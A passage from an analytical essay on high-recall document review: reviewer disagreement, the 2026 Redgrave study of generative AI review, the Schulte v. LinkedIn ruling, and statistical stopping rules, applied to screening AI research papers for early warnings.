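No team consistently beat the baseline in 2015. At most recall levels, especially high ones, the differences between entries were not statistically significant. The 2016 round used 34 topics and about 290,000 emails of former Florida governor Jeb Bush, but had only five participants. Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, still called the baseline state of the art. They found in simulations that reviewers could label single sentences instead of whole documents with similar accuracy and probably less effort.

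The baseline's success suggests that a simple loop with a person in it was hard to improve on at the time, though it had so few competitors that something better may have been possible. Anyone who sells a more elaborate triage system for AI papers should have to show that it beats the baseline.

### How often reviewers disagree

Trained reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. A common measure of their agreement is overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite a study by Ellen Voorhees in which professional assessors in an early TREC test had an overlap of between 42% and 49%. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) found lower overlap among lawyers reviewing documents from the merger of Verizon and MCI. Two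 professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents, which other lawyers had already reviewed for the merger. The two teams' overlap with each other was 28%, and each team's overlap with the original review was 16%.

Overlap limits the recall that anyone can measure. Suppose two reviewers each call $n$ documents relevant and agree on $k$ of them. Their overlap is $J = k/(2n-k)$. If the first reviewer's labels serve as the reference, the second reviewer's recall is

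$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

When one reviewer is scored against the other, an overlap of 49% gives a recall of 66%, and one of 28% gives 44%, even if both are equally good. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper bound for search systems. Waterloo and H5 exceeded that bound on all five topics, probably because they had consulted the lawyer whose judgement counted and could appeal afterwards. The limit depends on how closely the searchers' idea of relevance matches the judge's.

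In the Verizon experiment, the choice of reference judgments affected measured recall far more than whether people or software did the review. One of the two human teams had a recall of 84% when a senior lawyer settled its disagreements with the other team, but 53% when the original review was the reference, even though its labels were the same both times. Against the original review, the human teams scored 49% and 53%, and two automated systems scored 46% and 53%.

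Reviewers also often disagreed in other tests. Hedin and colleagues report that when new assessors rejudged documents previously marked relevant, they agreed on only 64% in 2007 and 62% in 2008. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, compared seven groups of reviewers. All seven gave the same label to 43% of the documents, but they agreed on "relevant" for only 9%. More detailed instructions may not help much. In *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012) found that assessors given full guidelines did not agree significantly more than those given a general description of the topic.

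Researchers disagree about the cause. The e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) contrasts Grossman and Cormack, who blame human error, with Webber, Chandar and Carterette, who think relevance is inherently fuzzy. Both explanations are probably right for some documents. A second reader would catch the fantasy football email, but the Topic Authority had to judge whether a message about leaving early for a stepson's football game belonged under "football and gambling", and ruled that it did.

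Labelling errors distort recall estimates even more when relevant documents are rare. In another 2009 task, on nearly seven million tobacco industry documents, the estimated number of relevant documents for one topic was about 95 using earlier labels and 26,404 using new ones. Most of the increase came from three sampled documents, each representing about 8,000 others, and Hedin and colleagues thought all three were mislabelled. The estimated recall of a keyword query on that topic fell from 89% to 2%.

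The same could happen in an audit of AI papers. In the earlier example, a system finds 50 of 100 relevant papers and rejects 98,000 papers. If the auditor wrongly marks 1% of the irrelevant rejects as relevant, an estimate from a random sample will include about 980 false misses. Estimated recall will then be 50/1,080, or under 5%, although true recall is 50%. Even a system that missed nothing would score only about 9%. A second reader should therefore check every paper that the auditor marks as a miss, which takes little time because there are few of them. The TREC organisers discussed a similar check for the documents that could change a score most.

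By 2011, several teams had reached recall "about as high as might reasonably be measured using current evaluation methodologies", according to that year's overview, as quoted by eDiscovery Daily. Beyond that point, a better system might not score higher.

### Real readers as the yardstick for AI papers

An institute considering triage software will want to know how many warnings it would lose by not having people read everything. TREC's human reviewers averaged 59% recall, and medical screeners also miss relevant studies. Nobody knows the recall of people who read AI abstracts all day. If it were also 59%, people who spent the 8,300 hours estimated earlier reading everything would find 59 of 100 warnings. Software with 65% recall would find more, although it would fall far short of a 95% target.

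To find out, the institute could give its usual readers and the software the same papers. The readers would work at their usual speed, and relevant papers would be as rare as they are in practice. A panel would then judge the papers on which the readers and the software disagreed, without knowing which of them had flagged each paper. This would avoid the one-sided appeals of 2009. The panel would also need to judge a random sample of the papers both had rejected, since people and software can miss the same relevant paper.

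The panel's members will also disagree, especially about near misses. Forcing them to agree would hide this, so it is more informative to report recall twice. Suppose all three members call 60 papers early warnings, and at least one member does so for 140. A system that finds 54 of the 60 and 84 of the 140 has a recall of 90% on the clear cases and 60% on the broader set. The first figure is the better test of the software, because a miss on a clear case is hard to attribute to a difference of opinion.

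## The 2026 Redgrave study and the court ruling on LinkedIn's review

The machine-learning systems in the TREC comparisons learned from documents that people had labelled. A large language model can instead apply a written description of what is relevant, without any labelled examples from the collection. In June 2026 Robert Keeling and three co-authors compared the two approaches in *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper from the US law firm Redgrave. The language model found 88% of the relevant documents, and a team of 24 people using active learning found 64%. The team's own quality check had put its recall at 100%, and this overestimate matters more for early warning than the difference between the two approaches.

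Weeks later, in Schulte v. LinkedIn, a federal magistrate judge in California refused to make LinkedIn disclose error estimates for its AI document review. The case shows that a court may require little proof from a company about the documents its review missed.

### Two reviews of the same documents

The collection held 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Keeling explains in *Results Are In*, an article on the blog of the software company Relativity, that a document did not count as relevant just because it mentioned opioids or sales. It had to contain evidence about compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Monitoring AI papers involves the same difficulty, because a paper can be on a related topic without being relevant.

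One review used aiR for Review, Relativity's generative AI tool. In the other, contract reviewers labelled documents ranked by Active Learning, another Relativity product. A subject-matter expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without knowing how either review had classified them, and his labels became the reference labels.

| | aiR for Review | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
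| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Relevant share of everything rejected | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The AI's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 220 of the 1,000 sampled documents, compared with about 120 for the team. For the whole collection, that is roughly 9,900 documents against 5,400. In a monitoring system, someone would have to read the 9,900. The 18 hours can't include that reading, because they would allow under seven seconds per document. At a minute each, the reading would add 165 hours, and the total would still be far below 1,123.

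The team scores slightly higher on F1, the combined score from the 2009 comparison, at 48% against 44%. Which review did better therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Keeling acknowledges the lower precision and argues that flagging more is often worth it in high-stakes cases. This is also true of early warning, as long as readers have time to check what is flagged.

The team's precision is surprisingly low for people who had read what they flagged. The expert disagreed with about six in ten of their positive labels and also found relevant documents they had missed. Carelessness alone would not easily produce both kinds of error on this scale. The reviewers probably understood the legal standard differently from the expert, and part of the AI's advantage in recall may come from instructions that happened to be closer to his reading of it.

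Several of those involved had an interest in the result. Relativity makes both tools and offers the paper to potential customers on a promotional page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, which calls the study independent. Cimplifi, which sells document review, hosted the data and supplied the reviewers. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company's role as neutral and says the reviewers did not know they were part of a study, which was a sensible precaution. The researchers also counted close calls against the AI, as Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR*, a critique for the trade publication Legal IT Insider. The commercial ties are a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, but less of a reason to doubt the failed quality check, which reflects badly on a Relativity product and a widely used method.

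### How uncertain the recall figures are

The expert labelled only 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents relevant. The recall figures rest on those 73, of which the team had found about 47 and the AI about 64. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval around the team's recall is

$$0.64 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{73}} \approx 0.64 \pm 0.11$$

The team's true recall was therefore probably between 53% and 75%. For the AI, the Wilson interval, which works better near 100%, gives 78% to 93%. Chance would not easily produce such a large difference between the two reviews, and even the top of the team's interval is far below 100%. The intervals account only for sampling error and assume that all the expert's labels were right.

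The same design would be much weaker for AI papers. If one paper in 1,000 is an early warning, an auditor would need to label 73,000 papers to find 73 relevant ones. At five minutes per paper, that would take more than 6,000 hours.

### Why the quality check reported 100%

The check failed because it looked only at documents that nobody had read. A relevant document could disappear in the following way.

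1. The software ranks a relevant document highly and shows it to a reviewer.
2. The reviewer reads it and wrongly marks it as irrelevant, so it drops out of the set that the team will hand over.
3. The software treats the label as correct and trains on it. It may now rank similar documents lower.
4. The team stops reviewing, which leaves the unread documents as the excluded pool.
5. The team draws a random sample from the excluded pool to look for misses. The rejected document cannot turn up there, because someone has read it.

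The check then calculates recall from the number of documents that reviewers marked relevant ($R$), the number of unread documents ($U$) and the relevant share of the sample ($e$):

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{R}{R + eU}$$

In the Redgrave study, the sample contained no relevant documents, so $e = 0$ and the formula gives $R/R$, or 100%. It would give the same result even if the reviewers had wrongly rejected nine-tenths of the relevant documents they read.

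The expert's sample came from the whole collection, including documents that reviewers had read and rejected. It contained about 26 relevant documents that the team had missed. Each sampled document represented 45, so the team had missed roughly 1,170 relevant documents. If the quality check was right about the unread documents, reviewers had read and rejected nearly all of the missed ones, and reading further down the ranking would have found very few of them.

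The third step could also push relevant documents into the excluded pool. Labelling a sample of that pool might uncover them, but if the labellers share the reviewers' misunderstanding of what is relevant, they will reject those documents again.

False alarms inflate the estimate too, because $R$ counts every document that reviewers marked relevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and reject 750,000, and a sample of the other four million suggests that 80,000 relevant documents remain there. Estimated recall is 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Further samples show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant were actually relevant, and that 300,000 of the rejected documents were relevant. Recall is really 225,000/(225,000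 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%.

The ACEDS article also cites real cases from a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman, Cormack and two colleagues, who used 169,000 documents from a live legal matter. In one case, a check on unread documents alone put recall at 94%, while sampling that included the reviewers' decisions put it at 65%. In another, the figures were 91% and 55%. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and picked cases that support the argument, but they still show that the Redgrave result was not a one-off.

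Keeling and his co-authors stress that the 64% measures the combined work of reviewers, quality control and software, not the algorithm alone. Cameron accepts this and concludes that a check has to cover people and machine together. Lawyers differ on which pool "elusion" refers to, which makes the mistake easier to make. The 3% in the table, which Keeling calls the team's elusion rate, covers everything the team rejected, while the team's own check covered only the documents it had not read. In a case that the law firm Sidley describes, the sampled pool included documents that reviewers had rejected.

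A triage system for AI papers could fail in the same way if a reader overlooked a table of working exploits and marked the paper as a near miss.

### Correction or persuasion

After the blind review, the expert reviewed again the 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had flagged. This time he could see the AI's reasoning and the passages it cited. He changed ten labels to relevant and six to borderline, and left the other 135 unchanged.

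Keeling treats the ten changes as corrections. The AI drew the expert's attention to evidence he had overlooked, and he was not just deferring to it, since he rejected its argument about nine times in ten. If the corrections were right, the sample contained at least 83 relevant documents, and the expert had missed 12% of them on his own. He may have missed a larger share, because he did not recheck the documents that he and the AI had both rejected.

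Cameron suggests that the AI may instead have persuaded the expert. A fluent argument with citations can persuade an unsure reader even if it is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily automation bias. Cameron writes that the study observed this bias, but that claim is too strong, because he also says that the study provides no way to distinguish a correct argument from a merely convincing one. No second expert judged the changed labels. The study also had no comparison group of documents that the expert reread without the AI's reasoning, and rereading alone might have changed some labels.

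At least some of the ten were probably real corrections. The TREC reviewers missed plainly relevant emails, and an expert who reads 1,000 documents to find 73 will make mistakes too. But the second look was as one-sided as the 2009 appeals, because it covered documents that the AI had flagged and the expert had rejected, with no equivalent for the human team. If all ten changes are right, the AI's recall is 74/83, or 89%, hardly different from before. The team's would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found.

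Cameron proposes an experiment that would separate the two explanations. In one possible design, a reader labels a set of documents alone, then reconsiders them after seeing the AI's case for the opposite label. The AI argues against both acceptances and rejections. A more senior, independent expert labels the same documents without seeing the AI's reasoning. If the reader changes a label to match the expert's, the change counts as a correction. If the reader moves away from the expert's label, it counts as persuasion. The reader should also reconsider some documents without seeing an argument, to measure the effect of a second reading.

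Having the AI argue for some labels that the independent expert considers wrong would also help. The AI's reasoning would be useful if it changed readers' minds in 10% of cases where the label was right and 2% where it was wrong, but only persuasive if the rate was 10% for both.

The Redgrave researchers did not test whether AI reasoning can persuade a reader to dismiss a true warning, for instance by explaining that a hacking result is only a near miss. For early warning, this is more dangerous than persuading a reader to raise a false alarm, which takes up some of a specialist's time. A dismissed warning is lost, and checking a sample of unread papers won't recover it. Readers should therefore record their own label before they see the software's reasoning, as the expert did in his first pass.

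### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The plaintiffs in Schulte v. LinkedIn are Premium subscribers who accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking. In May 2026, LinkedIn gave them 25 keyword search strings and disclosed that it would run aiR for Review on the matching documents, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that the AI would make the final decisions on relevance and that people would check samples from each category. The strings left 204,444 documents for the AI to review.

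The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the filtering by search strings and to have the AI review all the files of the 19 people whose documents were at issue. They also wanted figures on the AI's performance, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking its decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests in an order filed on July 1, 2026.

Beeler found that the plaintiffs had not shown any fault in the 25 strings used for filtering. The files of just two of the 19 people came to about 800 gigabytes, so reviewing everything would have been a heavy burden. She still ordered the parties to discuss the strings, and the plaintiffs could return to court if they failed to agree.

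eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning on the performance figures at length. Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands to inspect how an opponent searched for documents. A party that wants it must point to a specific deficiency in what it received, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review. The parties' protocol also required LinkedIn to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, and it had done so.

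Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. Peck's opinion carries weight because, as a judge in 2012, he wrote the first ruling that approved technology-assisted review. But "accept" overstates the ruling, because the plaintiffs never challenged that part of LinkedIn's plan, so Beeler did not have to examine how well the AI worked. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, note that she never said she was approving the use of AI. Her order does not bind other courts, and LinkedIn obtained it without having to provide an estimate of recall.

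An elusion estimate would have been more informative in LinkedIn's review than in the Redgrave study. Because the AI made the final decisions, most of its mistaken rejections would have stayed in the unread pool, where a random sample could find them. The sample would not have covered documents that the search strings removed before the AI screened them. An opponent who had won disclosure of the Redgrave team's check would have received a figure of 100%.

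Some courts and litigants have gone further. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* reports that the judge in City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt (2018) added an elusion test to an ordinary keyword search. In the Insulin Pricing litigation in 2025, another judge rejected a company's plan to sample only unread documents and ordered it to sample the full collection. The parties in James v. Cerebras Systems agreed to exchange their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). Stronger checks are evidently feasible, but a party usually has to negotiate for them or persuade a judge to order them.

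### What a reasonable search leaves unproved

US courts ask whether a search for documents was reasonable and proportionate, which roughly means that its cost was justified by the stakes and what it was likely to find. This standard is sensible for lawsuits because a search can easily cost more than the case is worth, and the court must eventually end arguments about process and decide the dispute. Important facts often appear in several documents or come out in testimony, so a trial can be fair even if some documents are missing. Under Rule 26(g) of the federal rules, a lawyer must also certify that a reasonable inquiry supports the response.

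The other side also has a strong motive to look for gaps. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing what an opponent hands over with other sources and looking for missing people and email threads. This safeguard is limited because only the party that did the search has the data to measure elusion, and its opponent must already have evidence of a gap to obtain the figures that might reveal one.

An early-warning system has no opponent with a motive to find its gaps. An institute that waited for someone to point out a missed paper would usually hear of it only after the capability had become known in some other way. A missed paper may also be the only warning for weeks, with no witness to supply the same fact. Calling a search "reasonable" describes how people conducted it and gives little indication of how much they found. The STAIRS lawyers were conscientious and found 20%, while the Redgrave team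 found 64% using an established method and passing its check.

Proportionality supports a different approach for research papers. LinkedIn wanted to avoid reviewing terabytes of data, but the abstracts of 100,000 papers fit into less than a gigabyte. An institute can have software read them all without first filtering by keyword. It also holds its own data, so it can estimate recall without anyone's permission, as long as it samples from all the rejected papers, whether a filter, the software or a reader rejected them.

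## The Callaghan and Müller-Hansen stopping rule and its rivals

Software can rank 100,000 papers by likely relevance quickly and cheaply, but people then have to decide how far down the ranking to read. The right place to stop depends on how many relevant papers remain unread, which nobody knows. Studies that report large savings from ranking often find the stopping point afterwards, using a collection that people have already labelled in full, which a live review doesn't have. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that the handbook of Cochrane, the main standard-setter for medical reviews, did not recommend stopping early.

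In 2020, two of those researchers, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, proposed a stopping rule based on a statistical test. In the largest comparison so far, it was the only one of 15 methods that never stopped before reaching its recall target. It does this by making people read far more documents than necessary, and the excess grows as relevant documents become rarer.

### Two simple rules that fail

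Many reviewers stop after a run of irrelevant documents, often 50 or 200. Take the earlier example, in which reading 2,000 papers turns up half of the 100 relevant ones, and suppose that the other 50 are scattered at random among the remaining 98,000. The chance that the next 200 papers are all irrelevant is

$$\left(1 - \frac{50}{98{,}000}\right)^{200} \approx 0.90$$

The reader would therefore probably stop at 50% recall. A ranking can also yield no new relevant records for a while and then yield another cluster of them. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) often saw this in the simulated reviews they describe in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*. They suspect that the software had been stuck on one kind of document.

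The other simple rule is to label a random sample at the start, estimate the total number of relevant documents and stop after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tried this on a hypothetical collection of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant. A random sample of 1,000 should contain 25 relevant documents. If it contains 23, the estimated total is 460, and the team stops after finding 437, a recall of 87%. If it contains 30, the estimate is 600, and the team reads the whole collection looking for 570 relevant documents when only 500 exist. By their calculation, the team stops too early 48% of the time and saves no work 29% of the time. The rule works as intended in the other 23%.

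A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it can require screening most of the documents. In one of the public health reviews, which had 804,919 documents, the initial sample gave an estimate of 400 relevant documents, plus or minus 451. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate that reducing the margin to 5% of the estimate would have meant screening 638,323 documents.

### The hypergeometric test

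Under the 2020 rule, people first read documents in ranked order, as in active learning. At some point they switch to reading the rest in random order, and after each document they test whether they can rule out that recall is still below the target.

Let $r$ be the number of relevant documents found in the ranked phase, $N$ the number of documents left at the switch and $K$ the unknown number of relevant ones among them. The reviewers then read $n$ of the $N$ at random and find $k$ relevant ones. Their recall is now

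$$\text{recall} = \frac{r + k}{r + K}$$

This is below the target $T$ whenever $K$ is greater than $(r+k)/T - r$. The smallest whole number for which that is true is

$$K^* = \left\lfloor \frac{r+k}{T} - r \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The reviewers suppose that exactly $K^*$ relevant documents were left at the switch and ask how likely they would then have been to find as few as $k$. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, gives the answer:

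$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{K^*}{j}\binom{N-K^*}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If $p$ is below 5%, they stop. They need to test only $K^*$, because finding so few would be even less likely if more relevant documents were left.

For example, a team with 10,000 abstracts reads the top 2,000 and finds 190 relevant ones. It then samples at random from the remaining 8,000, with a recall target of 95%. As long as the random sample contains no relevant abstracts, $K^*$ is 11, since 190 out of 201 is just under 95%. After 1,000 random abstracts without a relevant one, $p$ is about 0.23, so the team has to continue. After about 1,910, $p$ falls below 0.05 and the team can stop, having read about 3,910 of the 10,000 abstracts. One relevant abstract in the random sample would raise $K^*$ to 12 and the required sample to about 2,710.

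The 5% limit on stopping too early applies even when the ranking is poor, though the team then reads for longer because more relevant documents are left for the random phase. One weakness is that reviewers repeat the test after every document, which gives them many chances to get a low $p$ by luck. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not correct for this, but argue from their simulations that it matters little in practice.

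Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tested a version with no random phase, which treats the documents most recently read in ranked order as if they were a random sample. A ranked batch should contain at least as many relevant documents as a random one, so a batch with very few is, if anything, stronger evidence that few remain. This assumption fails if the software has been ranking relevant documents below irrelevant ones.

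Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran both versions of their rule 100 times on each of 21 labelled datasets, mostly medical, with a 95% recall target. The ranked version saved 17% of the reading on average and missed the target in 0.95% of runs. The random version saved 15% and missed the target in 3.29% of runs. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs, and the initial-sample rule missed it in 40%. Callaghan and colleagues later noted that recall was 53% or lower in the worst 5% of runs with the 50-document rule.

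Individual datasets vary widely around the average of 17%. In a computer science dataset, only 47 of 5,999 papers were relevant. When the software had found 45 of them, 5,029 papers were still unread, and the test had to rule out that three or more of those were relevant. By the formula, that requires a random sample of about 3,200 papers, none of them relevant. A dataset on proton therapy for cancer had 240 relevant papers out of 4,108. There the test had to rule out 13 or more relevant papers among 3,369 unread ones, which requires a sample of only about 690. The rule requires the least reading for broad topics with many relevant papers, but early warnings involve narrow topics with few.

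### Rival rules

Most rivals try to save this extra reading by getting an estimate from the documents that people have already read.

Knee detection uses the curve of relevant documents found against documents read. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, and the bend is the knee. Yang and colleagues describe Cormack and Grossman's version, which divides the rate of finds before the knee by the rate after it and stops when the ratio reaches a threshold. The threshold is 156 minus the number of relevant documents found, with a minimum of 6. Cormack and Grossman designed the rule with 70% recall in mind, and reviewers can't set another target. Reviewers also have to assume that finds won't pick up again once they slow down. When there are few relevant documents, the threshold is very hard to reach. A team that found 10 in its first 500 would have to read about 7,300 more without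 finding any before stopping.

Quant, which Yang and colleagues proposed themselves, uses the classifier's scores. If the classifier gives document $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being relevant, then

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{read}} p_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} p_i}$$

QuantCI adds a 95% confidence interval and stops screening only when the interval's lower end reaches the target. Both rules depend on well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of documents with a score of 0.1 are relevant. This is hard to achieve for rare documents, because few classifiers are accurate to a twentieth of a percentage point and an error of that size can double the estimated number of relevant papers. For 98,000 unread papers, an average score of 0.0005 gives an estimate of 49 relevant papers, and an average of 0.001 gives 98.

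Stevenson and Bin-Hezam use point processes, which are statistical models of events scattered along a line, and treat each relevant document as an event at some rank. They fit a declining curve to the rate of finds so far and extend it over the unread ranks to estimate how many relevant documents remain. One of their four curves comes from petroleum engineers, who use it to forecast the output of ageing oil wells. The method needs 10 or 20 relevant documents before it can fit a curve. It also assumes that the decline continues smoothly, which would be false if there were a cluster of relevant papers of an unfamiliar kind at rank 60,000.

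Chao's estimator comes from capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals they catch turn up only once, there are probably many they have never caught. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, replaced the repeated catches with five separate searches of the same collection, four by different classifiers and one at random. If $f_1$ relevant documents turned up in exactly one search and $f_2$ in exactly two, the estimated number that all five missed is

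$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

In their example, the searches found 92 relevant documents, 40 of them once and 33 twice. The formula gives $40^2/66$, or about 24 missed documents, for a total of 116. The true total was 120, within the 95% confidence interval of 103 to 145.

When some documents are harder to find than others, Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the number of relevant documents, so it tends to overstate recall. Bron and colleagues argue that their searches are independent because no classifier learns from another's finds, but all four classifiers used the same word counts, so they would all struggle to find a paper that describes a danger in unusual words. Only the random search avoids this problem, and it finds little when relevant papers are rare.

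Biased-urn methods modify the 2020 rule. The rule's hypergeometric test treats documents as balls drawn at random from an urn. A biased urn makes the relevant balls easier to draw, as a good ranking does, so if reviewers still draw few relevant ones, they can stop sooner. However, it is hard to know how strong the bias is. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research offers such a method as a free tool called Buscar and warns that it is validated only for a bias of 1, which is the same as the 2020 rule.

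Boetje and van de Schoot (2024) designed the SAFE procedure for screening software such as ASReview. It combines several conservative rules of thumb so that reviewers don't have to rely on one. The procedure is sensible for a team without a statistician, but it doesn't give the probability that the team has reached a particular recall.

### How often each rule missed its target

Repke and colleagues tested 15 methods, each with a range of settings, on 81 labelled datasets. Bron and colleagues ran their own method and several rivals 30 times on each of 94 datasets. The table gives results for a target of 95% recall. The last three rules have no adjustable target, so for them the table shows how often recall was below 95%.

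| Rule | Missed, Repke and colleagues | Missed, Bron and colleagues | Share of documents read, Bron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule, ranked version | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| QuantCI | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Quant | 91% | 0% | 82% |
| Chao, upper end of interval | not tested | 30% | 40% |
| Point process | 60% | not tested | not tested |
| Initial random sample | 51% | not tested | not tested |
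| Knee | no comparable figure | 7% | 82% |
| 200 irrelevant in a row | no comparable figure | 11% | 41% |
| Half the collection | not tested | 5% | 53% |

QuantCI got a perfect score from Bron and colleagues because it never signalled a stop at this target and so could not fall short of it. In the other comparison it did stop in many runs, and across all targets about 4% of its runs ended too early, some with up to half the relevant records missing.

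Quant's two results seem to contradict each other, most likely because the models' scores were calibrated differently. Bron and colleagues used one standard ranking method throughout, while Repke and colleagues switched between several kinds of model during each review, and they warn that some models' scores are not true probabilities. A team that changed its classifier could unknowingly turn a conservative rule into one that stops too early. The point-process result is also much worse than those from Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's own tests, in which the method usually reached its target without excessive reading.

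Chao's estimator has the most attractive trade-off for a team that can tolerate small misses. Its average recall was 96% with 40% of the documents read. It missed the target in three runs out of ten, often narrowly, so it gives a weak guarantee.

The 2020 rule's record comes partly from people with an interest in it, since Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the 2026 comparison. But Bron and colleagues, who had a rival method to promote, found no misses either. Both comparisons also show that the rule leads to extra reading. In more than half of its runs in the 2026 comparison, the rule had people read at least half of the documents remaining after they had reached the target. A rule with 95% confidence is allowed to miss one time in 20, and if it never does, people are reading more than the guarantee requires. Repke and colleagues found that accepting a lower confidence level safely reduced the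 excess by 23% on average.

Yang and colleagues tested the ranked version on news articles and found it even more wasteful. With a target of 90% recall, it required 17 times as much screening as stopping at the ideal point, compared with about three times for QuantCI. For one news category that made up only 0.2% of the collection, about twice the share assumed here for early warnings, the 2020 rule stopped so late that its results were off their chart for every target. Repke and colleagues left out datasets with under 1% relevant records, so their comparison is little guide to how any of the rules would do on AI papers.

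### Stopping when the decision would not change

All these rules treat recall as the goal. Aaron Fletcher and Mark Stevenson of the University of Sheffield argue that people usually screen documents to make a decision, and should stop when further reading is unlikely to change it.

Their first proposal, in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026), concerns reviews of medical tests. A doctor may only want to know whether a test detects more than 75% of cases. Each relevant study updates a pooled estimate of that share and its 95% confidence interval, and the reviewer stops as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of 75%. A second version instead sets a margin around the threshold that shrinks with each study, and the reviewer stops if every estimate so far has been outside the margin on the same side.

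They tested both on 135 questions from Cochrane reviews. On questions about detection rates, the interval version reached the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time and left 74% of the documents unread, with a recall of only 42%. On questions about false alarms, it agreed 97% of the time and left 85% unread, with a recall of only 31%. The shrinking margin saved more reading but was wrong on 19% of the detection questions. On detection rates, one setting of the knee method, an older rule, saved just as much reading, agreed with the full evidence 98% of the time and had a recall of 91%.

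The second proposal, *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026), puts a price on reading. Take a company deciding whether to file a patent, which it should not do if an earlier document already describes the invention. Let $b$ be the probability that such a document exists. Let $M$ be the difference in value between the right and the wrong decision if it does exist, and $A$ the same difference if it doesn't. Knowing the truth for certain would then be worth

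$$V = \min\big(bM,\ (1-b)A\big)$$

because the company, if it had to decide now, would choose the action with the smaller expected loss. If the next document has a probability $q$ of providing useful evidence and costs $c$ to read, the company should continue only while $qV > c$. Every irrelevant document lowers $b$, and one relevant document settles the matter.

On 1,000 test patents, half of which were ruled out by earlier documents, the simplest version of the rule required reading 3.4 documents on average and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A rule aimed at recall required reading 2,148 documents and always led to the right decision. At the price Fletcher and Stevenson set for reading, the shorter search was worth far more overall. In a second test, on medical reviews, one of their rules required reading 465 documents and was right 94% of the time, while a recall-based method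 required over 6,000 and was always right. In one setting, stopping after a fixed 100 documents did better than any of their rules.

For early warning, the share of cases the rule misses matters more than the 89%. In the patent search, the advice is to file unless an earlier document turns up, so the rule can't be wrong about a patent that has none. All the errors, about 109, must therefore have been among the 500 patents with an earlier document, and the rule missed it for about 22% of them. Early warning resembles the patent search in that one paper can change the answer, however many harmless papers there are. A method that misses a fifth of such cases is suitable only if a miss does little harm.

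The formula accounts for serious misses, since they make $M$ large. If one unread paper in 2,000 is a warning and each takes five minutes to read, reading on is worthwhile as long as settling the question is worth more than 2,000 readings, or about 167 hours. Most institutes would surely give a month of one person's time to learn of a serious new capability, so readers who followed the rule with accurate inputs would go far down the ranking. The rule's weak point is $q$, which Fletcher and Stevenson estimated from earlier searches whose answers they knew. Nobody has such a record for a danger that has not appeared before.

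A monitor also has more than one question to answer. After finding a paper on automated hacking, it still doesn't know whether an unread paper shows a model helping with pathogens. Decision-based stopping is better suited to narrow follow-up work. If an institute wants to know whether any freely available model can complete a particular attack, the team can stop reading and start testing once it finds one convincing paper showing that a model can.

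### Closed corpus, fixed question, correct labels

The 2020 rule assumes a closed corpus, meaning that the number of documents, $N$, doesn't change during screening, as do its rivals when they estimate what remains. The assumption suits a lawsuit, which has a fixed set of files, and a medical review, which searches up to a set date. But AI papers keep arriving, so passing the test on June's papers provides no assurance about July's.

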